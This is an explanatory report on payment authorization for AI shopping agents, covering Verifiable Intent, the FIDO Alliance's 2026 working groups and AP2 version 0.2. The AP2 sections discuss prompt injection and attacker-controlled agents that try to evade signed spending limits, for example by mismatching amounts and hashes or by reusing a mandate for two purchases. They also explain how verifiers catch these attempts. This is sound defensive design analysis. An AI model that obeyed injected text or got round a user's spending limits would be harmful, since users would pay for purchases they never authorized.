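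An open mandate states limits before a particular purchase is known. Borthwick and Msebenzi report that a verifier must reject an open mandate if it contains a constraint the verifier does not recognize. If the user had signed "aisle seats only" and the verifier ignored that constraint, the agent would have more freedom than the user gave it. As a result, a new type of constraint works only with verifiers that support it.

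Even the existing names could cause trouble. Borthwick and Msebenzi give the payment constraints names that begin with "mandate.payment", but Revka, another program that implements the format, uses "payment.amount" and "payment.allowed_payee" for two of them. A verifier that expected the longer names would have to reject a mandate with the shorter ones, even if its limits were sensible. In Mastercard's repository, the description of a sample script refers to "all 5 constraint types". Such inconsistencies are normal in a version 0.1, but this format needs exact agreement on names because it fails on anything unfamiliar.

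The user can also include preferences that are not enforced. Mastercard separates limits that a machine can check, such as the amount, payee and merchant, from descriptive fields, such as the product's name, brand, colour and size, which provide "informational context". If a user signs a request for red shoes and the agent orders blue ones from the right shop at the right price, the payment can still go through, and the signed description serves only as evidence afterwards.

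### What a verifier checks

*Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper on managing the financial risks of AI agents, lists what a verifier has to establish in autonomous mode. With the individual checks from Sarg's code filled in, the procedure for Thursday's tickets looks like this:

1. Signatures. The verifier starts with the credential provider's public key, which it must already trust, and checks layer 1. It takes the device's key from layer 1 and checks layer 2 with it. Then it takes the agent's key from layer 2 and checks layer 3. All the signatures use ES256, a widely used method that many passkeys also rely on.
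2. Expiry. The verifier compares the current time with the lifetime of each layer. An agent that signed its purchase an hour ago is too late, even if the user's limits are good for another three weeks.
3. Links between layers. Layer 2 contains a hash of layer 1. The verifier computes the hash itself and compares the two, and does the same between layers 3 and 2. It also checks that the payment and the order belong together. The agent's payment record contains a transaction number, which must equal the hash of the order in the merchant's record.
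4. Constraints. The verifier compares the final values in layer 3 with the limits in layer 2. Two tickets for 190 euros pass. Two tickets for 210 euros fail, although every signature is valid.

All four checks have to succeed, so their order affects only how soon a verifier notices a fault.

The third check is needed in addition to the first because a user can have two cards and approve purchases with the same phone. Both layer 1 records could then contain the same device key, and the signature on layer 2 would verify with either. The hash shows which card the user meant. Identity checks use the same technique. *SD-JWT VC Format*, documentation from Proof, a company that issues digital credentials, describes a hash that covers the signed credential and the fields its holder chose to disclose, so nobody can move the signature to a different presentation.

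In immediate mode, the user signs the final values, so the verifier has no agent signature or limits to check. It checks the first two layers and confirms that the payment refers to the order the user approved.

Borthwick and Msebenzi note that the user's signature covers the whole list of constraints, so an agent cannot delete one without invalidating the signature. But selective disclosure lets the holder of an SD-JWT withhold a field, and the signature still verifies. In the fourth check, a network should therefore insist on seeing every limit that concerns the payment before approving it.

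### What the merchant and the issuer see

Verifiable Intent splits both the user's instructions and the agent's purchase into an order part and a payment part, so the agent can send each company only what it needs. The merchant receives the order part, and the network receives the payment part, which the issuer also sees.

| Information in the credential | Merchant | Network and issuer |
|---|---|---|
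| The items in the order | Yes | No, only a hash of the order |
| Limits on shops and items | Yes | No |
| The final price | Yes, in its own order | Yes |
| Limits on amount and budget | No | Yes |
| The payment instrument | No | Yes |

If the agent buys a blood-pressure monitor from a pharmacy for 60 euros, the issuer learns the pharmacy, the amount and that it was within the limit, but not what the user bought. Banks know roughly this much about card payments today, so the format mainly prevents a loss of privacy. If the issuer had to check the user's complete instructions, it would receive a detailed shopping list with every purchase.

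Verifiable Intent is more of an improvement in what it reveals to the merchant. In AP2 version 0.1, the intent mandate that the agent sent to the merchant could contain the user's maximum. A shop that knows a customer has authorized up to 200 euros has a reason to quote 199. Verifiable Intent puts the maximum in the payment mandate, which the merchant does not need to see.

*Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026), a commentary from a company that sells a related product, says that neither the merchant nor the network sees the other's data, and that this separation is structural rather than a matter of privacy policy. This is true of the items and the spending limits, but both sides know the price, and the format doesn't stop them from exchanging records another way.

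The shared hash also lets them put the two halves back together when a cardholder disputes a purchase. The merchant produces the order, the network hashes it, and a match with the transaction number shows that the payment was for that order. Until then, the hash reveals very little about the order. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the hash of the same name over an order that the merchant has signed, so an outsider trying to guess the contents would also have to guess the merchant's signature.

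None of this hides anything from the agent, which creates both halves of the purchase and has access to the user's limits. The company that runs the agent can therefore assemble a fuller shopping history than the merchant or the bank can. The company's terms and the law determine what it may do with that data.

### What the specification leaves out

Mastercard lists six matters as out of scope: how the records travel between companies, how companies manage keys, how credential providers enrol, the programming interfaces of agent platforms, dispute resolution, and regulatory compliance. Leaving out record transfer and platform interfaces is reasonable for a format meant to work with many protocols. Leaving out disputes matters more to users. Fourez says that a clear audit trail will let the parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", and the same overview that excludes dispute resolution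 lists unclear liability among the problems the format addresses. The record can show that the agent paid 400 euros against a limit of 200, but not whether the bank, the merchant, the agent's developer or the user bears the loss. *Quantifying Trust* likewise classes Verifiable Intent as a method of authorization and adds separate rules for settlement.

The overview mentions PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, for information only and does not claim compliance. This leaves open whether a limit that a European customer signs on Monday counts as their authentication for a payment on Thursday.

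Borthwick and Msebenzi found a different omission. The constraints describe the purchase but not the conditions when it takes place. An agent may hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading, or to pay from a digital wallet that has since run out of funds. They propose a further family of constraints that require the verifier to fetch a fresh signed statement from an outside service, for example that the exchange is open, and to stop the purchase if the statement is missing, too old or negative. The gap is smaller for ordinary card payments, because the issuer already checks the available funds. Both proposers work for businesses named in the draft, and Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check, though not the wider family. Their examples are still sound, because a mandate remains valid even when circumstances change after it is signed, such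 as when a band cancels its concert.

Pico makes a broader objection, that proof of authorization does not show whether an agent deserves trust, and says that section 9.2 of the specification "names that gap explicitly". But according to the body of the article, section 9.2 only provides an optional slot, called "agent_attestation", for a statement about the agent, and a companion document describes trust in the agent's behaviour as a gap. The slot allows the format to be extended, which is hardly an admission that something is missing. Pico also has a commercial reason to stress the gap, since the article ends by promoting Commit, a product meant to fill it.

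The underlying point holds with or without section 9.2. Mastercard promises evidence that an agent's actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user", and the three layers contain nothing about how well the agent chooses. An agent could buy the two worst seats in the hall for 199 euros when better ones cost 120 and still pass all four checks. The agent's key also doesn't show who built it. Mastercard handles that in Agent Pay, its acceptance programme for agents, which has a registration step called "Know Your Agent", according to the website Legal Context Protocol. Merchants can use registration to identify the agent and Verifiable Intent to check what the user allowed it to spend. The user still has to judge from the results whether the agent spends the money well.

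## April 2026: the FIDO Alliance announces its work on AI agents

In autumn 2024 a Mastercard executive asked Andrew Shikiar what the FIDO Alliance thought of shopping by AI agents. Shikiar admitted that the Alliance had not thought about it much, according to *FIDO’s Vision for Passkeys, Digital Identity and AI Agents* (2026), an interview write-up by the identity company Dock. At the beginning of 2026 Google offered AP2 to the Alliance. Mastercard then offered Verifiable Intent.

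OpenAI joined the Alliance in mid-April 2026 and took a seat on its board. The company said it had joined "to participate in emerging work to evolve authentication for agentic intelligence", according to Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Joins FIDO Alliance to Shape How Phones Authenticate AI Agents*. OpenAI added that once agents act for people, others must be able to verify the agents and see that they follow what the user clearly intended.

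OpenAI's board seat made it eligible to chair a working group, which only board-level members may do, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Become a Member* page. Two weeks later, it was co-chairing one. Companies normally apply for the board after at least six months of active work as a Sponsor, the level below. Biometric Update's *OpenAI joins FIDO Alliance to help AI agent authentication push* announced OpenAI's board seat and called the company the newest member, so the Alliance seems to have made an exception.

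### The three areas of work

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its plans on 28 April and divided them into three areas.

- Verifiable user instructions. Users should get a clear, phishing-resistant way to authorize an agent without exposing their credentials. For the concert tickets, something the user has formally approved would replace "two tickets, 200 euros at most" in a chat window.
- Agent authentication. A service should be able to check that an agent acts for an authenticated user and within set limits. The ticket site could then admit the user's agent and still turn away a ticket tout's bot.
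- Trusted delegation for commerce. Agents should be able to make purchases within boundaries the user controls, with an authorization that the companies handling the payment can verify.

The first area comes with the promise that agents will "only perform approved actions", but a signed instruction can't guarantee that. An agent can still attempt an unapproved action, and the signature helps a shop or bank recognize and refuse it only if somebody checks.

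The second area's name is slightly misleading. A service has to establish who the user is, which agent is acting and what the user allowed, and this area covers the link between the first two. Shikiar told Dock that the Alliance had deliberately chosen to focus on the identity of the person behind the agent. Under this approach, a shop can accept an unfamiliar agent if it can trace the agent to an accountable person and see what that person authorized. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead starts with a directory of known agents.

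### One new working group and one old one

Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, and its vice-chairs come from Amazon, Google and Okta. Its task is to work out how users can delegate actions securely and privately, and how to distinguish what the user does from what the agent does. The marketing news site PPC Land interpreted the involvement of CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, as a sign that the group wants to cover health care as well as shopping. That may be right, but the announcement does not mention health care.

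Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Payments Technical Working Group, which is to write the specifications for agents' purchases. The FIDO Alliance (2025) had already launched a Payments Working Group on 29 April 2025, with chairs from the same two companies. PPC Land nevertheless described this group as new too, and Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* discussed both groups under the heading "New working groups". The mistake is understandable, because the announcement introduces both under "New FIDO workstreams".

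The group's original assignment, which did not involve agents, was to collect requirements for authenticating payments, assess existing solutions, and write guidelines for using passkeys alongside card-industry procedures such as EMV 3-D Secure. Issuers use that procedure to check the cardholder during an online purchase. American Express, Discover, PayPal and Royal Bank of Canada were among the first participants. By the time Google and Mastercard brought their texts, many of the companies that would have to accept an agent's payment had already been meeting for months.

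The FIDO Alliance (2015) membership agreement, an earlier version of the current one, lets every member ignore a finished specification or build a competing one. In the April announcement, Visa supported interoperable authentication standards but did not mention AP2 or Verifiable Intent. American Express said it would continue to develop its own kit for agent purchases. OpenAI chairs the sign-in group, but the announcement lists no contribution from the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI runs with Stripe.

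### What it means to donate a protocol

Google wrote that it was "transitioning ownership" of AP2 to the Alliance. But member companies always keep ownership of their intellectual property, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO IPR Summary for Proposed Standard Specifications issued after January 1, 2020* (2020). Google may have agreed to special terms, but more likely it handed over responsibility for the text and its future versions and kept any patents it has.

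What the rules require from patent holders is a promise. Members of a technical working group, and members that contribute material, promise to license the patents needed for a finished standard to anyone in the world, free of royalties. The promise has several conditions and gaps:

- It takes effect only when the specification becomes a Proposed Standard, the last stage of the process.
- Anyone who sells or distributes a product under it has to implement the complete specification.
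- It lasts for the life of the patent. A company that leaves the Alliance remains bound, and so does anyone who later buys the patent.
- A group member can exclude a patent during a 90-day period after a draft goes out for review, unless the patent covers a contribution that the member originally offered royalty-free. A patent advisory group then tries to settle the matter.
- Companies that neither belong to the group nor contribute promise nothing.

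Neither Google's post nor the April announcement mentions patents, so it is unclear whether the two companies offered their texts royalty-free from the start. This could matter to a small firm building a business on AP2 before the standard is finished. Patent claims came up during the work on WebAuthn, and a W3C advisory group looked into a disclosure, decided that the specification needed no changes and recommended that work continue (W3C, 2017).

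The donation changes control of the specifications more than their ownership. Before April, Google could publish a new version of AP2 at will, and Mastercard could do the same with Verifiable Intent. An official FIDO version needs the approval of a working group and then of the board, both by vote. The donation also changed how the Alliance works, since it had always developed its specifications among members. Shikiar told Dock that the public repositories for both texts would stay open and that anybody could raise and comment on issues there. AP2's documentation still directs developers to a repository under a Google account. It also says that both working groups will continue the standardization, although the announcement had assigned that work to the Payments group alone.

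### From a draft to a certified product

A contributed text passes through these stages:

1. The chair of the working group receives the document and schedules a vote. A simple majority is enough to accept it as material.
2. The group develops a working draft. Its members may build and use test versions, but may not distribute them to the public, even free of charge.
3. By a supermajority vote, the group turns the draft into a review draft. The Alliance's secretary sends it to all members, and the 90-day period for excluding patents begins.
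4. The group and the board decide together whether the text is ready. Once the group's chair recommends it, the board has 45 days to vote.
5. If the board approves, the text becomes a Proposed Standard and the patent promise takes effect.

Under the 2015 agreement, a supermajority in a working group meant 66% of those voting, with more than half of the eligible members present. To approve a standard, the board needs a "full" supermajority, which the agreement defined as 66% of all eligible members. In a body of 40, a supermajority could be as few as 14 votes, while a full supermajority would take 27. Missing a board vote therefore has the same effect as voting no, and a standard needs broad support from companies that compete with one another.

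The Alliance also certifies products. In the interview with Dock, Shikiar said that there were more than 1,500 certified products for user authentication and that most tenders in that field now start by requiring certification. An agent platform or wallet would have a strong reason to seek certification for payments, but the Alliance first needs a stable specification to test it against.

In April the FIDO Alliance had no finished standard for AI agents. It announced a plan and two starting texts, AP2 version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent version 0.1. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* pointed out that AP2's version number still marked it as a pre-release, and PPC Land noted that the Alliance had given no timetable for drafts. The 90-day period alone meant that no text submitted at the end of April could become a FIDO standard before late July.

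FIDO2, the pair of specifications behind passkeys, gives some idea of how long the process can take. Members of the Alliance submitted the FIDO 2.0 texts to W3C, which set up its Web Authentication group in February 2016. In September 2017 the FIDO Alliance (2017) published a review draft of its overview of FIDO2, with a warning that it was "not intended to be a basis for any implementations". According to *FIDO Alliance and W3C Achieve Major Standards Milestone* (Lamandé, 2018), WebAuthn became a Candidate Recommendation, the step before final approval, in April 2018. Brett McDowell, then the Alliance's executive director, said this meant W3C considered it ready for commercial use. Final approval came in 2019, about three years after the group started.

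At that pace the payment specifications would be finished in spring 2029. They could well be finished sooner, since AP2 came with sample code and does not need a second standards body to approve changes to every browser. But in the interview that Dock published in August 2026, Shikiar expected agents from outside companies to be buying from shops at scale in roughly 18 months, which means early 2028. If both estimates hold, shops and banks will spend a year or more relying on drafts or their own protocols.

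A finished standard would not guarantee adoption. Shikiar says FIDO's protocols had existed for close to a decade before passkeys caught on. He credits three later changes, none of which involved new cryptography: letting private keys sync between a user's devices, giving the technology a single name and logo, and publishing design guidelines for websites.

### Reception and Google's motives

Most of the first reactions were favourable statements from companies on the Alliance's board, released with the announcement. Jeff Malnick of the password manager 1Password made the most specific point. He thought that the cryptographic tools already existed, and that the hard part was tying a person's intent to an agent's action in a way that holds across companies.

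Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, gave a related reason for a standard, saying that without coordination, protocols would increasingly differ in how they represent consent and limits. The mismatched names for payment limits in Verifiable Intent are a small example.

Prove, a company that sells identity checks, supplied a supportive quotation in April and a more critical article in May. Soffio (2026), in *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward*, praised the plan but said it had "holes". Soffio argued that AP2 and Verifiable Intent cover what an agent may spend and do, but not whether a real, verified person is at the start of the chain or whether the business at the other end is legitimate. Soffio also found the handling of disputes underspecified. Prove has an interest in describing the first gap as large, because it would like to fill it with its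 own registry of keys, but Verifiable Intent does leave enrolling users to credential providers. The second gap is smaller when the user names the allowed merchants, because a fake ticket site would not be on the list.

PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* observed that the donation, though presented as altruistic, would also help Google stay deeply embedded in the field. Christopher Miller, an analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research, called it "classic Google" and described such donations as part of how incumbents stay relevant: "Make it free and cement their engagement." Google said it donated AP2 because the Alliance's ownership would keep the protocol neutral between platforms and let a community lead it.

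Miller has a good case on influence. Whoever writes the first draft usually sets the vocabulary, and the working group is starting with Google's concept of mandates. Google also supplies a chair and a vice-chair of the new authentication group. Its broader shopping protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, supports purchases inside Google's AI search and can use AP2 for payment. Each shop that adopts AP2 to sell through another agent therefore becomes a little easier for Google's agent to buy from.

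Yet Google's explanation can also be true. The Payments group, where the announcement places AP2, has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, and Google cannot get a text approved there alone. If the text becomes a standard, competitors can implement it without paying Google for patents, even if Google later leaves. Shikiar describes a standard as "collective commoditization", meaning that competitors agree to stop competing over one layer of technology and build on it together. Google can accept that for payment authorization because it earns its money elsewhere. It has given up sole control of AP2 but kept a great deal of influence, which is fair to other companies as long as they use their votes.

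Only part of the "community" can vote on AP2, though. According to PPC Land, board membership costs 60,500 dollars a year and Sponsor membership 30,250. Companies with up to 100 employees can join as Associates for 3,250 dollars, but according to the Alliance's table of benefits, Associates cannot join the working groups. A small ticket shop that joins as an Associate can comment on AP2 in the public repository but cannot vote on it.

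### The $5 trillion forecast

The announcement cites unnamed analysts who estimate that agentic commerce could reach 5 trillion dollars worldwide by 2030. An article by Shikiar from the same day identifies them as the consulting firm McKinsey. In October 2025, *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025) projected a range of 3 to 5 trillion dollars, including 900 billion to 1 trillion in the United States. The Alliance quoted only the top of the global range.

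McKinsey tried to measure "orchestrated revenue", the value of consumer sales in which agents play a part. This is different from the income of the companies that build agents, and it isn't necessarily new spending, since a shopper who buys headphones through an agent might have bought them anyway. The range covers goods but not services or trade between businesses. In a footnote, McKinsey calls the numbers "early estimations" based on US Census data and forecast adoption rates, which is a weak basis for a worldwide total.

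An agent can also take part in a sale without paying for anything. In *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues (2026) repeated the forecast in January, describing it as the amount of commerce that agents could "mediate", and distinguished six levels of automation. At level 1, the agent compares three pairs of headphones and the shopper does the rest. At level 2, it fills a basket for the shopper to approve. It doesn't buy anything until level 3, where it follows rules set beforehand, for example to buy a pair of trainers when the price drops below 80 dollars at a trusted shop. The article does not divide the 3 to 5 trillion among the levels, and Mahajan and colleagues expect shoppers to keep the final decision on things like luxury handbags.

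Signed spending limits matter mainly from level 3 upwards, so the forecast is little guide to how much trade depends on the Alliance's work. Shikiar told Dock that the projected billions or trillions would not materialize without trust built on technical protocols. That may be true of agents that pay on their own, but a shopper who takes an agent's advice and then pays by card as usual needs no new standard. The forecast also probably excludes concert tickets, one of Google's example uses for AP2 version 0.2, because they are a service.

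## AP2 version 0.2: how an agent pays while the user is away

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on 28 April 2026, the day it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. Version 0.1 worked mainly for users who were present to approve the finished order. With version 0.2, a user can sign limits in advance and leave, and the agent can later prove that a purchase falls within those limits.

Version 0.1 had three mandates, for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2 has two, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay. Each can be open, which sets out the user's limits before anyone knows the exact purchase, or closed, which covers one finalized purchase.

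An open mandate uses limits that a program can check, as Verifiable Intent does, instead of the ordinary language of the old intent mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still gives the example of a user who wants concert tickets "close to the main stage", but the agent would have to translate this into a list of acceptable ticket categories before the user signs.

### Who receives which mandate

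AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, assigns tasks to five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the credentials provider and the trusted surface. The credentials provider supplies the means of payment and may be a digital wallet. It need not be the company that vouches for the user's key in Verifiable Intent, although the two roles have similar names. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate, for example in a banking app or a browser. One company can play several or all of these roles.

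The trusted surface is the only role that may never use a language model. The other roles may use one to communicate, but they must run their checks in ordinary code that gives the same result every time. AP2's designers treat every agent as a possible attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone other than its user.

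| Party | Task | Mandate | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approves the limits or the final order | Reads both on the trusted surface | None directly |
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and, if the user is away, signs the closed mandates | Holds both | Receives both |
| Merchant | Signs the checkout and fulfils the order | Checkout | Issues the checkout receipt |
| Credentials provider | Releases a payment token | Payment | Receives the payment receipt |
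| Network | May supply the token; carries the payment | Payment, if it takes part | May receive the payment receipt |
| Payment processor | Processes the charge | Payment, inside the token | Issues the payment receipt |

An issuer can still decline a payment that has passed every AP2 check, because AP2 neither defines nor changes how issuers process payments. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, leaves out the issuer's processing for the same reason.

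### The user signs the limits

The purchase that follows is illustrative. The fields and checks come from AP2, but the shops and prices are invented.

A user wants a particular pair of running shoes within a week, for at most 100 dollars including tax and delivery. Shop A and shop B both sell them, and the user is willing to buy from either. The agent drafts two open mandates, the trusted surface displays them, and the user approves them with a fingerprint. The user's device then signs both.

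The open checkout mandate contains:

- one pair of shoes, identified by each shop's product code
- the two allowed merchants, shop A and shop B
- the agent's public key
- an expiry time 604,800 seconds (seven days) after signing

The open payment mandate contains:

- an amount between 0 and 10,000 US cents
- the two shops as allowed payees
- the user's card as the only allowed means of payment
- the hash of the open checkout mandate
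- the same agent key and expiry time

Another program that steals these mandates can't use them, because only the holder of the agent's private key can create a valid closed mandate from them.

The item check compares product codes, so the agent has to look up the codes before the user signs. If a third shop offers the same shoes for 60 dollars on the fifth day, the agent cannot buy them there without going back to the user.

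AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour, but an agent waiting for a price to fall may need the whole week.

The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, while a complete sample mandate uses 20,000 for a limit of $200. If an agent wrote 100 to mean dollars and the verifier read it as cents, the limit would be $1 and the purchase would fail harmlessly. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a verifier that read 10,000 cents as dollars would raise the user's limit from $100 to $10,000.

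### A checkout at 92 dollars

On the fourth day, shop A lowers its price. The agent requests a checkout, and shop A returns one for 92 dollars: 85 for the shoes and 7 for tax, with free delivery. The shop signs the checkout so that no one, including the agent, can alter the terms unnoticed.

AP2 leaves communication between the agent and the shop to another protocol, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, once the shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2, neither may fall back to an ordinary checkout. Otherwise a compromised agent could skip the mandates. A UCP checkout expires after six hours by default, so shop A does not have to hold the price for the rest of the week.

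The purchase then continues:

1. The agent's software hashes the signed checkout and creates two closed mandates. The checkout mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash. The payment mandate contains the same hash, shop A as payee, the card and the amount, 9,200 cents. The agent signs both with its own private key.
2. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credentials provider. The provider verifies the signatures and expiry times and compares the purchase with the limits. The amount is below 10,000 cents, shop A is an allowed payee and the card is the right one, so the provider releases a token for this purchase.
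3. The agent sends shop A the token and the open and closed checkout mandates. It discloses shop A's entry in the list of merchants but hides shop B's. Shop A checks the signatures, the item and its own place on the list. It also hashes its latest checkout and compares the result with the hash in the mandate. If the price had changed in the meantime, the two would differ and the shop would reject the mandate.
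4. Shop A passes the token to its payment processor, together with the hash of the signed checkout and the hash of the open checkout mandate. The processor reads the payment mandate inside the token and verifies that both hashes match.
5. The processor submits the payment, and the issuer approves it.
6. The processor signs a payment receipt for the agent, the credentials provider and, where relevant, the network. Shop A signs a checkout receipt with an order number and sends it to the agent. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

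The hashes keep these documents together. Let $J$ be the shop's signed checkout, $O_c$ and $O_p$ the open checkout and payment mandates, $K_c$ and $K_p$ the closed ones, and $H$ the hash function. In simplified form,

$$
\begin{aligned}
O_p &\ \text{contains}\ H(O_c)\\
K_c &\ \text{contains}\ H(J)\ \text{and}\ H(O_c)\\
K_p &\ \text{contains}\ H(J)\ \text{and}\ H(O_p)
\end{aligned}
$$

Because $H(J)$ is in both closed mandates, nobody can use the payment for a different order. $H(O_c)$ and $H(O_p)$ link the agent's purchase to the limits the user signed. The copy of $H(O_c)$ in the open payment mandate stops an agent from combining the budget for the shoes with an instruction to buy something else. The credentials provider never receives a checkout mandate, so it cannot check that last link by itself, and the processor checks it in step 4.

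$H(J)$ also reaches companies that are not supposed to learn what the user bought. To stop them from guessing the order and checking the guess against the hash, AP2's specification requires the merchant to use a signature type that includes fresh randomness. According to UCP, AP2's security notes are less strict and accept any signature type if the checkout contains something unpredictable, such as UCP's unique checkout number. AP2's developers have an open issue on reconciling the two rules.

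### Checking the items

The item check is harder than the price check because a mandate can list alternatives. In the documentation's example, a user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for red shoes and socks passes, but an order for both red and blue shoes fails, as does one for shoes without socks.

For longer lists, AP2 suggests treating the check as a flow problem. A program matches the units the user asked for with acceptable units in the order, using each unit only once. Let $q_i$ be the quantity the user asked for under requirement $i$, $c_j$ the quantity of item $j$ in the order, and $F$ the largest number of units the program can match. The order passes only if

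$$F = \sum_i q_i = \sum_j c_j$$

For the running shoes, all three numbers are 1. Suppose shop A adds a shoe-care kit for 8 dollars. The total is now exactly 100 dollars, which the credentials provider would approve, but the item check fails because the order contains two units and only one matches.

However, the merchant is responsible for that check in AP2. It protects an honest shop from an agent that orders the wrong thing, but a dishonest one that added the care kit could ignore the result. The credentials provider can't see the items, so the user depends on the agent noticing the kit before it signs, or on the signed order as evidence in a dispute.

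### A checkout at 108 dollars

Suppose instead that shop A charges 98 dollars for the shoes and 10 for delivery. The price of the shoes is below the user's limit, but the limit applies to the whole payment of 108 dollars, so a well-built agent would keep waiting.

An agent might mistakenly sign closed mandates for 10,800 cents. The credentials provider compares this amount with the 10,000-cent limit, refuses the token and returns a signed receipt with an error. Shop A would not have noticed the problem, because it is an allowed merchant selling the right item and does not receive the payment mandate, which contains the price limit. The user's 100-dollar limit therefore depends on checks on the payment side.

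An agent that an attacker controls could try to get around the limit by writing 9,200 cents in the payment mandate while the hash refers to the 108-dollar checkout. The credentials provider would approve this, since it sees only an acceptable amount and a hash. The mismatch appears when shop A tries to charge 108 dollars with a token for 92 dollars. AP2 requires the processor to verify that the token is "appropriately scoped to the Checkout", but the specification does not explicitly require it to compare the two amounts. It probably should, even though most processors would refuse the charge anyway.

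It is also unclear what happens if the user is willing to pay the extra 8 dollars. AP2 defines an "invalid mandate" error, which is final, and an "unresolved constraint" error, which can bring the user back to approve the closed mandates in person, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*. The definitions do not make clear which error applies to a price above the limit, so two credentials providers could treat the same 108-dollar checkout differently.

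### When the user is present

If the user is there to approve the order, the flow is much shorter. Shop A signs the 92-dollar checkout, the agent drafts the closed mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the user. Once the user provides a fingerprint, their device signs both mandates. This flow has no open mandates, and the agent doesn't sign anything.

The credentials provider and the merchant still check the signatures and hashes, but have no limits to compare with the purchase. The user only needs to approve the 108-dollar checkout to accept it.

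According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this flow, with the trusted surface and the merchant communicating directly. The mandates leave better evidence than a click on "buy", but a user who is looking at the final price needs them less. Most of the practical value of version 0.2 is in the other mode, where the agent pays while the user is away.

### The rule against buying twice

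On the fourth day, shop A sells the shoes for 92 dollars and shop B sells them for 95. A faulty agent creates closed mandates for both orders from the same pair of open mandates. Each payment is below 100 dollars and each order contains one pair, so both can pass the checks described so far. The user ends up paying 187 dollars for two pairs.

Under AP2's rule against double spending, the agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. For example, the agent may try again if shop A sends a rejection because it has sold out, but it may not go to shop B if shop A accepts the order.

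The shopping agent is responsible for complying. Credentials providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates or cancel an earlier token, but are not required to. This reliance on the agent is odd because AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker.

AP2 keeps the language model away from the signing key. Ordinary code inspects each closed mandate before signing it, and the model can't tamper with the stored receipts. An injected instruction to buy from both shops would therefore fail at the second signature. This protection does not help if the agent's developer is dishonest or has made a mistake in the signing code. The security notes address the rule to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This is probably an error, since the model is the part least able to guarantee compliance.

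Aviv and colleagues list the reuse of one open mandate for several purchases as a threat, and their security requirements make verifiers responsible for rejecting such reuse. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines AP2 and three other protocols on the assumption that an agent may repeat requests and misuse its credentials. A rule that only the agent enforces offers no protection under that assumption.

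The credentials provider is better placed to enforce the rule. Both payment requests for the shoes contain the same open payment mandate and name the same card, so they would normally reach the same provider. It would only have to store the hash of each used mandate until the mandate expires. AP2 already needs this kind of record to enforce budgets for repeat purchases. Requiring it for single purchases too would add little work, so the FIDO Alliance's payments group has good reason to change "MAY" to "MUST".

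The rule can also stop the agent from buying anything. If shop A's server crashes after receiving the mandates, the agent may never get a receipt. As written, the rule has no exception for that case, so the agent has to turn down shop B's offer even though it has bought nothing.

An agent also cannot split the items in one open checkout mandate between shops. If the user asks for shoes and socks in a single mandate, the same shop must supply both. AP2's designers left split orders for later because they have not yet settled how to prevent duplicates.

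### Accepting the provider's signature instead of the user's

In the flow described so far, the user's own device signs the limits, which AP2 calls the User Credential model. The user holds a digital credential from an issuer that merchants trust, such as a bank. The agent sends the proposed mandates to the user's wallet, which displays them and signs them with the credential's key. In the documentation's example, the user confirms the purchase of a rabbit for $150. The agent's request contains the text for the screen and the mandates as separate objects, so the wallet has to check that they match before it signs.

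AP2 also allows a Trusted Agent Provider model. The company behind the agent displays the mandates in its own app, gets the user's approval and signs with a key on its own server. Merchants and credentials providers keep a list of agent companies whose signatures they accept. The user signs nothing, and the business trusts that the platform's signature "implies user consent", as UCP describes it.

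This model is very convenient. Few people have the required kind of payment credential, and the model works without one. The agent company can start as soon as merchants and credentials providers accept its key, and users can approve purchases in an app they already have.

But every verifier has to decide which companies to trust. Most will trust a large agent company, while a new one may have to persuade merchants and wallets one by one. With a user credential, a verifier that trusts the bank can accept limits for any agent the user chooses.

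The bigger drawback is weaker proof of the user's consent. When the user's device signs, a merchant can show that someone used a key that a bank had linked to the user, but when the agent company signs, the merchant can show only that the company reported the user's consent. If the user says they never asked for the shoes, the mandate cannot disprove it, and the evidence that might, such as a record of the fingerprint check, is on the company's servers. A thief who gained control of the company's signing system could also create mandates for all of its users, whereas a stolen phone endangers one person. AP2 requires the company to keep the key out of its agent's reach, but a merchant cannot check whether it does.

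AP2 aims to provide "non-repudiable" proof of the user's intent, meaning proof that the signer cannot later disown. In this model the agent company signs the mandate, so the company is the party that cannot disown it. This still gives a merchant more than a private log of button presses would, because the company has committed itself to exact limits and cannot rewrite them after a dispute begins. Many merchants would reasonably accept the company's signature if it also promised to cover purchases its users had not approved, but AP2 contains no such promise.

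A bank could accept company signatures for a 92-dollar pair of shoes but require the user's own key for a 5,000-dollar holiday. An AP2 mandate is not necessarily signed by the user. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation, for example, carry a key named "agent-provider-key-1".

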